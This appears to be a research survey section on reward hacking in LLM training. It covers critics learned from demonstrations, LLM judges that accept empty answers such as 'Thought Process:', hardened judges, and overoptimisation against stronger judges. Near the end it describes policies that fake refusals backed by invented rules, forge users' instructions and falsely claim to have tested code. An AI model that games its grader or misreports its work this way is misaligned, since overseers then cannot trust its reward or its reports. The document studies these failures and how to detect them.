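An exploit raises the proxy reward without improving quality. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' proof runs, cutting the traces from 474 tokens to nine raised the reward, but it also improved the model's predictions of held-out proofs to the level of supervised training. The long traces had made those predictions slightly worse. On mathematics, the policy returned to longer reasoning where it helped, which also suggests that shortening the traces was not an exploit.

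A model can behave efficiently under the objective and still fail a developer who wanted it to reason. Zhou and colleagues' JEPO run is the clearest case, because the model lost its traces and some of the accuracy it had before training. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that the models in the proof runs also lost reasoning that longer training might have made useful. "Failure mode" therefore describes these collapses better than "exploit". NOVER's keyword traces are closer to an exploit, because they earned reward by suiting the scoring model while doing little to work out an answer.

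## Training runs against a critic that learns from demonstrations

A critic learns to distinguish experts' answers from the policy's, while the policy learns to produce answers that the critic mistakes for an expert's. This should weaken exploits over time, because anything the policy does much more often than the experts helps the critic identify the policy's answers. But the critic can also identify them by features unrelated to quality, and the policy may learn a new exploit faster than the critic learns to recognise it.

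### Cycling and forgetting

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use a standard result for the best possible critic. If a feature occurs in a share $f_E$ of expert answers and a share $f_\pi$ of the policy's, an answer with that feature comes from the expert with probability

$$D = \frac{f_E}{f_E + f_\pi}$$

They found an ominous tone in about 10% of human stories, but in more than half of the stories by a policy trained only for a fixed judge's approval. If the rates were 10% and 50%, the best critic would give an ominous story 0.17 and any other story 0.64, so training would make the policy write fewer ominous stories. If the critic kept up with the policy, this pressure would stop once the policy's rate reached 10%, where both kinds of story score 0.5. If the critic lagged, the policy's rate might fall to 1% before the critic adjusted. The critic would then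 give an ominous story 0.91 and any other story 0.48, and the policy would start writing more ominous stories again.

Damani and colleagues trained a policy to write stories, using a fixed judge's verdict multiplied by a critic's score as the reward. When the critic was given the full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely. When the critic was given short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead, training was steadier and the judge's verdicts were more favorable.

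The cycles get worse when the critic forgets old tricks. When neither the experts nor the current policy uses a trick, the formula gives 0/0, so the critic's current training data doesn't determine the trick's score. The critic can then stop recognising the trick, and the policy can exploit it again. Adding old outputs to the critic's training data keeps the score low, but the critic may then go on penalising a feature the policy once overused, even after the policy uses it only as often as the experts do.

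### RARO's safeguards

Cai and colleagues call their method RARO. The same language model serves as both policy and critic. The critic doesn't see the policy's reasoning trace, and it writes out its own reasoning before giving a verdict. Half of its comparisons use current outputs, and half use outputs from a replay buffer, which stores all past outputs. For mathematics, the critic is instructed to decide which answer is correct, so it is directed towards correctness from the start.

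The researchers removed one component at a time in runs that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems. The model's accuracy was 29.6% before training.

| Version | Accuracy | Failure reported |
|---|---|---|
| full method | 41.3% | none |
| separate policy and critic models | 39.4% | none described |
| no tie option | 38.6% | none described |
| critic sees one answer, not a pair | 36.9% | the policy's reward varies much more |
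| critic does not reason | 35.9% | the critic always declares a tie |
| no replay buffer | 35.4% | the critic's reward oscillates after about 300 steps, then it defaults to ties |

The choice of test questions alone gives each accuracy a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the evidence for the tie option and the shared model is weak. The three larger drops are more convincing, and the table may understate them because Cai and colleagues tested the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that did best on validation problems. If a run collapsed late, the tested copy could be from before the collapse.

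The tie rewards help explain the collapses. The critic earned 0.55 for declaring a tie, so it did best to name an answer only when it was more than 55% sure. A critic that can't tell the answers apart earns only 0.5 on average by guessing, so it does better by always declaring a tie. The policy then earns 0.6 for every output, so its learning stalls, but it isn't exploiting the critic.

Letting the critic declare a tie is useful when the policy's answer is as good as the expert's. Without ties, the critic has to guess, so a correct answer gets a reward of 0 or 1 at random. The same happens when a critic sees only one answer and can't tell whether it came from the expert or the policy, which is probably why the policy's reward varied so much in that run.

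The tie option may also have made the critic lenient. After about 150 steps, the critic called around 70% of comparisons a tie, although the finished policy answered only 41.3% of test problems correctly. Unless the policy was far more accurate on its training problems, many wrong answers must have tied with correct ones and received a reward of 0.6.

### From arithmetic to poems

In Countdown, another of RARO's tasks, the model must combine four given integers into an expression that equals 24. GPT-5 wrote the demonstrations. RARO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 2.0% to 54.4%, close to the 57.7% the model reached with a true checker. Supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations gave 40.7%. The better of two other rewards, one based on log-probability and the other on perplexity, gave only 2.2%.

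Cai and colleagues suspect that the initial model's probabilities carried too little information. The number of possible solutions may also have mattered. A probability reward credits a trace only for making the expert's expression more likely, whereas a critic can determine that a different expression also equals 24. The log-probability reward also had a floor, so all traces that left the expert's expression with a log-probability below −10 received the same reward.

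The gap between RARO and training with a true checker was larger on DeepMath, where checking an answer often means solving the problem. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.5% accuracy with RARO and 66.2% with the checker. The critic had still learned something about correctness. Accuracy rose to 68.4% when Cai and colleagues used the critic to choose among 16 of the policy's answers in a knockout tournament, with no expert answer present.

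For poetry, the demonstrations were about 40,000 published poems, with prompts that GPT-5 wrote to fit them. GPT-5 also judged the results, and preferred the 7-billion-parameter policy's poem to the human one in 25.0% of comparisons, up from 1.2% before training. Supervised fine-tuning reached 5.9%. However, the policy's and critic's rewards oscillated during training, and the validation score also oscillated as it rose. Cai and colleagues do not determine how much of the oscillation reflected several equally valid styles and how much was harmful instability.

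The tie reward may have contributed here too. For poetry, the critic earned only 0.5 for declaring a tie, and a guess earns at least that much on average, so the critic had no incentive to declare ties. Cai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

There is also less evidence that the poetry critic learned to recognise quality. The knockout tournament did not change the largest model's win rate of 25.0%, though it raised the 3-billion-parameter model's from 17.2% to 21.9%. In one published verdict, the critic's reasoning first describes a poem as relating directly to the Titanic disaster and later as not explicitly using tragedy. By contrast, the critic's published verdict on a DeepMath problem, an integral, includes a correct solution. No person rated the poems, so their higher scores could partly reflect GPT-5's preferences.

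### Form before correctness

Some critics teach a policy only the form of the demonstrations. Damani and colleagues normally multiply the critic's score by a checker's verdict, but as a control they trained policies on the critic's score alone. One task was to fix faulty Python programs, with 22,000 human fixes as demonstrations. The policy learned to make small edits, as people do, but its accuracy did not improve. They explain that edit size is directly visible in the demonstrations, whereas correctness is only implicit. Training on the critic's score alone also did not meaningfully raise accuracy on Countdown-Code, a version of Countdown in which the answer is a small program.

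On that second task, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues got much better results from a critic alone (*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, 2026). Their critic is a separate model, so they could enlarge it without changing the policy.

| Task | Smaller critic | Larger critic | True checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| multiplying four-digit numbers | 86.1% (0.6B) | 94.9% (4B) | 93.8% |
| Countdown-Code | 71.8% (1.7B) | 87.8% (32B) | 85.8% |

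The table shows that a critic can learn more than form, but not that training with a critic is as efficient as training with the checker, because the runs with a critic lasted longer. Critic size can't fully explain the difference from Damani and colleagues' result, because their critic had 3 billion parameters, more than the smaller one here. Bou and colleagues also used newer models and trained for up to 4,000 steps.

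Their critic sees one answer at a time and gives a verdict without reasoning. Both choices lowered accuracy in RARO. One likely reason they did less harm here is that the policy's reward is the critic's probability instead of a sampled verdict, so an uncertain critic gives 0.5 every time rather than a random 0 or 1. RARO's results show what helped one small critic, and a larger critic with a different reward may not need the same safeguards.

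Bou and colleagues also compared a critic with a frozen judge. They asked a policy to write research abstracts without naming a field, though all the real abstracts were biomedical. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was given the field and compared each output with a real abstract. With this judge, the policy's reward rose steadily, but 125 of its 128 final abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a critic that kept training, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical and stayed about as varied as before. By the formula above, a theme that fills 98% of the policy's outputs but hardly any real abstracts would score close to zero. The two scorers were different models and computed the reward differently, so the critic's training may not explain the whole difference.

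### Rewards learned from expert traces

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic on the experts' reasoning traces as well as their answers. For each token, the critic gives a probability $D$ that the reasoning so far is good, and the token's reward is

$$v = \ln D - \ln(1 - D)$$

A probability of 0.5 gives a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.999 gives 6.9, and the reward has no upper limit. The researchers therefore clipped extreme rewards. They also kept a replay buffer of the 50 most recent batches and updated the critic three times for each policy update.

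Clipping made little difference in a test that kept the other safeguards in place. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 58% on GSM8K both without clipping and with limits of −5 and 5. It reached 52% with limits of −10 and 10, but this drop probably reflects variation between runs, because looser limits should behave more like no clipping. Fanconi and colleagues did not test the replay buffer or the extra critic updates separately.

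The labels in the critic's training data mattered much more. Fanconi and colleagues expected a critic trained only to separate expert traces from policy traces to learn style, so they labelled a policy's trace good if its final answer matched the expert's and bad otherwise. They also planted errors in expert traces and labelled those bad, so that expert style alone would not earn a high score. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 31% on GSM8K without answer matching and 56% with it. Answer matching raised the reward's correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.47, and the planted errors raised it to 0.54. The reward's correlation with format fell from 0.28 to 0.11 in the version with all the planted errors.

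Matching final answers is close to what a rule-based checker does, so the method works without a separate verifier only where answers are easy to compare, such as the numbers and multiple-choice options in these experiments.

Training often went worse when the critic scored more tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 85.8% on GSM8K when the critic scored only the last token, compared with 38.4% when it scored every token and 70.1% after supervised fine-tuning. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the policy's reward noisier. On MMLU-Pro, some of the learned rewards rose without a lasting gain in accuracy, which is the usual sign of an exploit. Training also averaged the token scores over each output and gave every token the same advantage, so the policy received no signal about which steps had scored well.

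The token scores can still help find mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in correct GSM8K traces and looked for the sharpest fall in reward. With a Llama critic that scored every token, the sharpest fall came within one token of the error in 65.8% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. But the critic had trained on planted errors of the same kinds, so it may be less accurate at finding a wrong assumption or a missing step.

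### What checkable tasks leave untested

A trace contains hundreds of tokens, so it gives the policy a lot of form to imitate. The policy could learn to announce a check the way an expert does, without carrying it out. When the answer is a single number, there is almost nothing to imitate except the number. A critic that sees only answers puts no direct pressure on the style of the trace, but it also can't tell whether the trace supports the answer.

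This advantage shrinks as answers get longer. Damani and colleagues' critic never saw the reasoning behind a bug fix, yet the policy still learned the form of human fixes without becoming more accurate. The advantage depends on how much of the scored text can vary without affecting its quality, and much of a poem or a legal opinion can. Success on Countdown shows that a critic can teach reasoning when sounding like the expert is not enough to pass, but it is weaker evidence about tasks where sounding like the expert might be enough.

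Bou and colleagues trained a policy against a critic to write abstracts for US medical research grants from their titles alone. People with or studying for a biomedical doctorate saw a real and a generated abstract side by side. They mistook the real one for the generated one 44% of the time before the policy was trained and 55% afterwards, but error margins of about nine points make the gain uncertain. Five language models rarely made this mistake before the training and made it 35% of the time afterwards. The later abstracts contained more coherent arguments, including hypotheses based on preliminary findings. Since the policy saw only a title, it must have invented those findings. The critic rewarded them because real abstracts contain such findings, and it could not check whether the experiments had taken place.

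In their successful runs on checkable tasks, Cai, Bou, Fanconi and their colleagues all used accuracy measured by a true checker to choose which checkpoint to report, even though the checker did not set the reward. This matters most when training oscillates, because a good checkpoint may be followed by a much worse one. For poems, Cai and colleagues had only GPT-5's ratings to choose by, so a checkpoint that exploited GPT-5's preferences could have looked like the best one.

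## Tests of fixed judges with wrong, empty and hedged answers

Unlike a critic, a judge usually stays fixed throughout training, so a developer can test it before training a policy against it. The developer gives the judge a question, the reference answer and a response known to be worthless, repeats this for many questions, and records how often the judge accepts the response (the false positive rate). The test takes little work because nobody has to grade a response such as a single colon, which is wrong for every question.

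### A run that ended in one phrase

One such test began with a failed training run. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 30,000 web questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its divergence from the initial policy surged, despite a KL penalty with a beta of 0.01. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained policy's outputs contained only "Thought Process:" and another 3% were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these outputs.

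### Ten responses without content

Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten responses: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from five sets: the multi-subject exam collection of Su and colleagues, NaturalReasoning (open-ended questions), and three mathematical sets, GSM8K, MATH and the AIME competition. In the table, "worst" is the false positive rate for the response that the judge accepted most often.

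| Judge | Multi-subject, average | Multi-subject, worst | All five sets, average | All five sets, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% | 12.4% | 57.7% |

Claude 4 had the lowest average on the multi-subject set, but it averaged 25.6% on MATH and 28.2% on AIME. It accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of the MATH questions. All of these judges were prompted to answer NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

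A judge's error rate on the worst phrase matters more than its average across phrases, because a policy can write the same phrase every time. On the multi-subject set, GPT-4o accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer to 28.9% of questions. A policy that answers 20% of those questions correctly would earn more reward by writing only that phrase. A policy that answers half of them correctly would earn less that way, but it could still gain by using the phrase on questions it almost never gets right.

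### Prompts, votes and size

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the response. They saw Claude 4 do this. They removed the question from the prompt so that judges couldn't solve it. In a separate test, they asked judges to reason step by step, sampled five verdicts and took the majority. The table shows average false positive rates over the ten responses.

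| Questions | 72B, standard | 72B, no question | 72B, reasoning and vote | 7B, standard | 7B, no question | 7B, reasoning and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 34.6% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 34.5% | 15.2% | 2.3% | 23.9% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 95.5% | 12.8% | 0.7% | 87.6% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 81.0% | 22.1% | 6.1% | 51.6% |
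| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 38.1% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Removing the question from the judge's prompt nearly eliminated false positives in mathematics. On NaturalReasoning, the larger judge still accepted half of the empty responses, so the judge solving the question itself can't be the only cause. NaturalReasoning's open-ended questions are also the closest to those in fields that lack a checker. Zhao and colleagues warn that a judge in such fields often needs the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. They report only false positives for this change, so it is unknown how many correct answers the judge rejects without the question.

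Reasoning and voting had no consistent effect. Zhao and colleagues tested them only together, so it is unclear which one made the smaller judge so much more lenient on GSM8K. A majority vote corrects errors only when the votes differ, and five verdicts from one judge are likely to share its mistakes. Using different judges may not help much either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that their nine votes together were worth about two independent ones.

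Larger judges were not reliably stricter. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the false positive rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, but that model's verdicts on genuine answers barely agreed with GPT-4o's. The rate rose at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The two LLaMA3 judges, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, had average false positive rates of 76.9% and 80.6% over the five sets.

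### Hardened judges

Training the judge worked better. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these sentences as wrong answers. They added these examples to the 160,000 graded responses that Su and colleagues had used to train their own judge, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. This judge accepted the ten responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case. It agreed with human graders on genuine answers about as well as Su and colleagues' judge did (a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 compared with 0.91).

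Much of this resistance seems to come from the ordinary training examples. Su and colleagues' judge, which has the same base model but was not trained on the fragments, accepted the ten responses 1.1% of the time on average, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. Part of that drop may be due to the prompt, which was different for the two trained judges than for the untrained one. Training on the fragments made the most difference on NaturalReasoning, where it lowered the average from 5.2% to 0.7%.

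None of the ten responses appeared in the training data, but many resemble the fragments that did. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) tested a much wider range by searching automatically for short, natural-looking responses that a judge wrongly accepts. It counted a judge as failing a question if the judge accepted any response in the collection. By this strict measure, six general-purpose judges failed on more than 90% of questions in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, while Zhao and colleagues' hardened judge failed on 2% to 10%.

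Most of these responses were far less effective individually, with a median false positive rate of 30.3%. But Qwen3-30B, which is newer than the Qwen2.5 judges in Zhao and colleagues' tests, accepted the single word "Okay," for 85% of the MATH questions. The responses were also less effective when Li and colleagues appended them to an actual wrong solution, with false positive rates of at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges and zero for Zhao and colleagues' and Su and colleagues' judges.

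Discarding suspicious responses before they reached the judge helped one judge much more than another. Li and colleagues removed every response that contained special characters, role labels or verdict words. The false positive rate of Omni-Judge, a specialised judge for mathematics, fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. For Qwen3-30B it fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words also fooled that judge.

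Variety in the training examples also mattered. Omni-Judge accepted about 10% of unfamiliar responses when Li and colleagues trained it on responses drawn evenly from nine types, and 32% when they trained it on a random sample from the same collection.

A judge's false positive rate also depends on its prompt and on how researchers interpret its verdict, so the same model can get very different results. Zhao and colleagues found that General-Verifier, another specialised judge, accepted a blank space for 66.8% of MATH questions. Li and colleagues tried the same ten responses on that judge and dataset and recorded no acceptances. Differences in the prompt or in how the researchers interpreted the verdict probably explain the gap.

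### Strict rules and lenient models

Rule-based checkers mostly make the opposite error, rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used sets of rules on mathematics answers that GPT-4o had labelled correct or incorrect. More than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct. But the rules accepted only 86% to 93% of the correct answers on average, and 35% to 58% on general science questions. One rejected answer was 45° where the reference was π/4. The rules also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which can solve problems whose answers take more complicated forms.

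Language models used as judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. In a comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. But one set of rules accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, and one reward model accepts only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejects 39.2% of correct ones.

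Huang and colleagues combined rules with a model by asking the model only about answers that the rules reject. The combination accepted about three percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone, and more than 98% of all the answers it accepted were still correct. However, an empty response fails the rules and goes to the model, so the combination is no stricter than the model alone on worthless text. False acceptances can do more damage in training than false rejections, so the small loss in precision understates the risk.

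Huang and colleagues then tested models with 13 patterns of worthless answer, including empty symbols, gibberish and prefixes that claim the answer is correct. Models that write out reasoning before their verdict accepted up to 77.9% of the answers in a pattern. xVerify, which is trained to give its verdict directly, accepted at most 1.1% in any of the six patterns in the main results. Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer can steer a judge's written reasoning. But asking for a direct verdict isn't enough to make a judge reject worthless answers. Zhao and colleagues' standard prompt also asked for only a YES or NO, and LLaMA3-70B still accepted most empty responses. The strictest judges in both studies gave direct verdicts and had also been trained to judge.

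Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.4% of the empty symbols in this test, though it had accepted most of Zhao and colleagues' punctuation marks on MATH. Huang and colleagues' usual prompt for untrained judges omits the question and includes an instruction to reject nonsense such as random strings. If they used that prompt here too, the low rate is consistent with the 2.8% that Zhao and colleagues measured on MATH without the question.

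### Accuracy on genuine attempts

A judge can grade real attempts accurately and still accept empty responses. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 questions for *VerifyBench*, each with one correct and one wrong model answer, all checked by at least two people. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that accepted most of the ten empty responses, graded 94.3% of the benchmark's answers correctly. The benchmark's wrong answers are real attempts at the question, so a high score doesn't show whether a judge would reject an empty response such as a single colon.

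Without the reference answer, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and most other judges lost between 5 and 19 percentage points.

Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 answers on which five strong models had split three to two. Only 291 are correct, so a judge that rejects every answer scores 70.9%. GPT-4o scored 72.6%. Llama-3.3-70B scored 54.7%, so it must have accepted many wrong answers. The best judges, including gpt-oss-120b, reached 87.9%.

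Llama-3.3-70B's score looks worse than it should because the model was one of the five whose disagreements defined the set. On any answer with a three-to-two split, either two or three of the five are right, so their average accuracy must be around 40% to 60%. The prompt also affects scores. Qwen2.5-72B scored 62.4% on the harder set with Yan and colleagues' prompt and 78.3% with Zhao and colleagues' prompt.

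### Lists, restatements and borrowed format

Empty responses don't test whether a judge rewards hedging, such as the list of possible causes for the bridge collapse. Suppose a policy considers four causes equally likely, and one of them is right. Naming one cause is correct 25% of the time, so listing all four gives a higher expected reward if the judge accepts more than 25% of such lists. More generally, if the best single guess is right with probability $p$ and the list contains the right answer with probability $c$, hedging gives a higher expected reward when the judge accepts more than $p/c$ of the lists that contain the right answer.

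A developer could measure this rate by putting each reference answer in a list with several wrong candidates. Testing the same lists without the reference answer, as a control, would help separate credit for the right answer from general leniency.

Zhao and colleagues' prompt covers part of this problem. For multiple-choice questions with several correct options, it requires a response to include "all and only" those options. For other questions, it tells the judge to reject an ambiguous solution, but judges with the same prompt accepted blank spaces, so the instruction gives little assurance that they will reject ambiguous answers.

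VerifyBench provides indirect evidence about hedging from questions whose correct answer has several parts. GPT-4o correctly graded 87.1% of answers with multiple numbers, compared with 94.8% of numerical answers overall. Llama-3.3-70B correctly graded 78.0% of answers to questions with several correct options, compared with 92.1% for questions with one. Yan and colleagues found that judges often rejected a correct set of values because its order differed from the reference. Some of the errors are false rejections, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean that judges reward hedging.

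Many of the first sentences in Zhao and colleagues' training data only restate the question, for example by saying that one needs to find the mode, median and average of the donations. The hardened judge learned from these examples to reject restatements. None of the ten test responses restates a question, so the test results don't show how often other judges accept restatements.

Formatting can also fool a judge that resists other tricks. Qwen2.5-14B accepted 16.4% of Huang and colleagues' answers with HTML and Markdown markup, but at most 2.3% for each of the other five main patterns. A closer test of imitation would put wrong content into the layout of each reference answer.

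### From a hole to an exploit

A static test can show that a judge accepts a particular worthless response, but not that a policy will learn to write it. Huang and colleagues tested a small reasoning model as a judge that ran after a rule-based checker, both before and after they fine-tuned the model to grade answers. The first two rows of the table cover genuine answers that the rules had rejected.

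| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers that are correct | 68% | 73% |
| Correct answers accepted | 49% | 62% |
| Empty symbols accepted | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Gibberish accepted | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| Exploited in training | no | yes, after about 450 steps |

Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate, but the policy trained against it learned to fool it with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish. The original judge was twice as likely to accept gibberish, yet the policy trained against that judge didn't exploit this. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was not strong enough to find the original judge's weaknesses. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same starting model learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge.

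Chance may partly determine whether a policy learns to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Li and colleagues trained policies on MATH ten times with Qwen3-30B as the judge, changing only the random seed. Five runs collapsed into outputs that the judge wrongly accepted, although the judge had the same weaknesses in all ten. On GSM8K, three of ten runs collapsed. After Li and colleagues hardened the judge, none of the 20 runs collapsed. This is stronger evidence for hardening than a static test provides, but it comes from a single judge on mathematics questions.

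A low false positive rate is also limited evidence that a judge is reliable, because it covers only the responses that the researchers tried. General-Verifier failed on less than 4% of questions with Li and colleagues' collection, but on 32% of MATH questions with another type of attack. The newest judges in these tests date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for judges released in 2026.

The policy's answers also change during training, and stronger models may make mistakes that are harder to catch. Gupta and Joshi cite a result in which a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. They recommend measuring both kinds of error on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

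## Training runs against a judge, re-scored by stronger judges

A judge's weaknesses do harm only if the policy learns to exploit them during training. One way researchers check for this is to train the policy on judge A's verdicts, save checkpoints, and later score the checkpoints' answers with a stronger judge B, whose verdicts are not used in training. If A's scores keep rising while B's level off or fall, the policy has probably learned to exploit A.

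Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the amounts by which the two judges overrate an answer of true quality $r^*$. The gap between their scores is

$$(r^* + e_A) - (r^* + e_B) = e_A - e_B$$

True quality cancels out of the gap between the two judges' scores, so researchers can measure the gap without knowing the true quality. But any error that both judges make also cancels out. If a policy inflates both judges' scores equally, there is no gap, and B's rising scores look like real improvement.

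### Overoptimisation curves

The design goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied reward models. Human labels would have been too expensive for the number of measurements the researchers needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then trained policies on a proxy's scores and measured the gold score during training.

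The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy, this formula fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The gold score peaks where its derivative is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and returns to its starting value at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$, and the peak's location is very sensitive to $\beta$. For illustration, if $\alpha$ is 1, lowering $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 106 nats to 403 nats. The policy's size mattered less. The gold score rose less for a 6-billion-parameter policy than for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but it peaked at almost the same divergence.

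Gao and colleagues mainly blame the fall in the gold score on outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy trained on answers where longer was better will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the fall, because it would only slow the gold score's rise.

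The gold model defines quality in this set-up, so $e_B$ is zero. Gao and colleagues note that the experiment therefore omits any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also warn that the curves may not hold for models that can actively manipulate the proxy, which they did not expect of the models they trained.

### Judges trained to imitate a stronger judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with language models as judges. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an openly released reasoning model, which scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. Some of these models gave only a score. Others first learned to copy the gold judge's written reasoning and score, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward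 that fell as the squared error of their scores grew. The reinforcement learning mostly taught them to finish their verdicts in the right format.

None of these judges saw a reference answer. Most judges in *VerifyBench* were less accurate without one, so the results may overstate how easily a policy would fool a judge that sees the expert's answer.

Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters then trained for up to 1,200 steps on the smaller judges' scores. With judges that gave only a score, most policies reached or approached their own judge's maximum of 9, but the gold judge's scores eventually fell steeply for all of them. With a larger judge, the gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented the decline. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar effect of size on arithmetic problems, where policies fooled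 the larger judge in a model family less.

In training runs against 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges that had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, the gold judge's scores kept rising until the end of training. The difference had little to do with how closely the judges agreed with the gold judge before those runs. The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

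| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Result according to gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | exploitation |
| 14B, score only, with grading criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | exploitation |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 85.1 | exploitation |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | high scores |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | high scores |

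The two 4B judges differed by less than a point in agreement, but training against them produced opposite results. The 14B judge with grading criteria had the highest agreement in the table, and policies still exploited it. A developer who chose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of answers could easily have picked one that policies would exploit.

Longer reasoning by the judge also helped. Policies trained against an 8B judge that reasoned for about 43 tokens exploited it more than those trained against one that reasoned for about 200. Policies whose judge reasoned for about 980 tokens did better on average than either group.

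### A refusal that earned full marks

The high scores came from a trick rather than better answers. The gold judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B judge and found the same trick throughout. When asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the policy wrote that platform rules did not allow it to write text of any kind. It then added a line saying the response had ended, a comment praising the response as a correct refusal, and an invented rule banning essays, 350-word texts and advice on habits.

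The gold judge gave this answer a 9. Its written reasoning treated the invented policy as real and found nothing adversarial in the answer, although its instructions told it to check for adversarial content. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target the trick, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge that played no part in the training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answer with a fixed competitor's. The Llama policy won 89.6% of the creative-writing comparisons, ahead of much stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). On difficult technical prompts, it won only 39.1%.

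A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, won 90.8% of the creative-writing comparisons and 86.2% of the technical ones, about level with OpenAI's o3. When a user asked for a Python script that takes a screenshot from a video every ten seconds, the policy wrote one, claimed to have tested it, and appended a forged copy of the user's request with extra demands, such as two exact headings and a final word, "done". GPT-4.1 treated these demands as the user's and marked the competing answer down for ignoring them. The benchmark corrects its scores for style, but this correction evidently doesn't catch forged instructions.

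Here both judges make the same error, so the gap between their scores disappears. On the gold scores alone, the reasoning judges look like a successful safeguard, and only reading the outputs showed otherwise. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to work well. Their results also fit a less favourable explanation, that a judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning may copy its blind spots too, so a policy trained to fool the copy also fools the original. When a judge learned to reason by reinforcement alone, the tricks that policies learned against it did not fool the gold judge.

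It is unclear how often an exploit carries over to an unrelated judge. The policies that started from the two Qwen models did much worse on Arena-Hard-V2, so the evidence for this comes from one initial model. A reference answer might have helped the judge, since an expert's essay on habits looks nothing like a refusal. But the judge that accepted "Thought Process:" in Zhao and colleagues' failed run had reference answers too.

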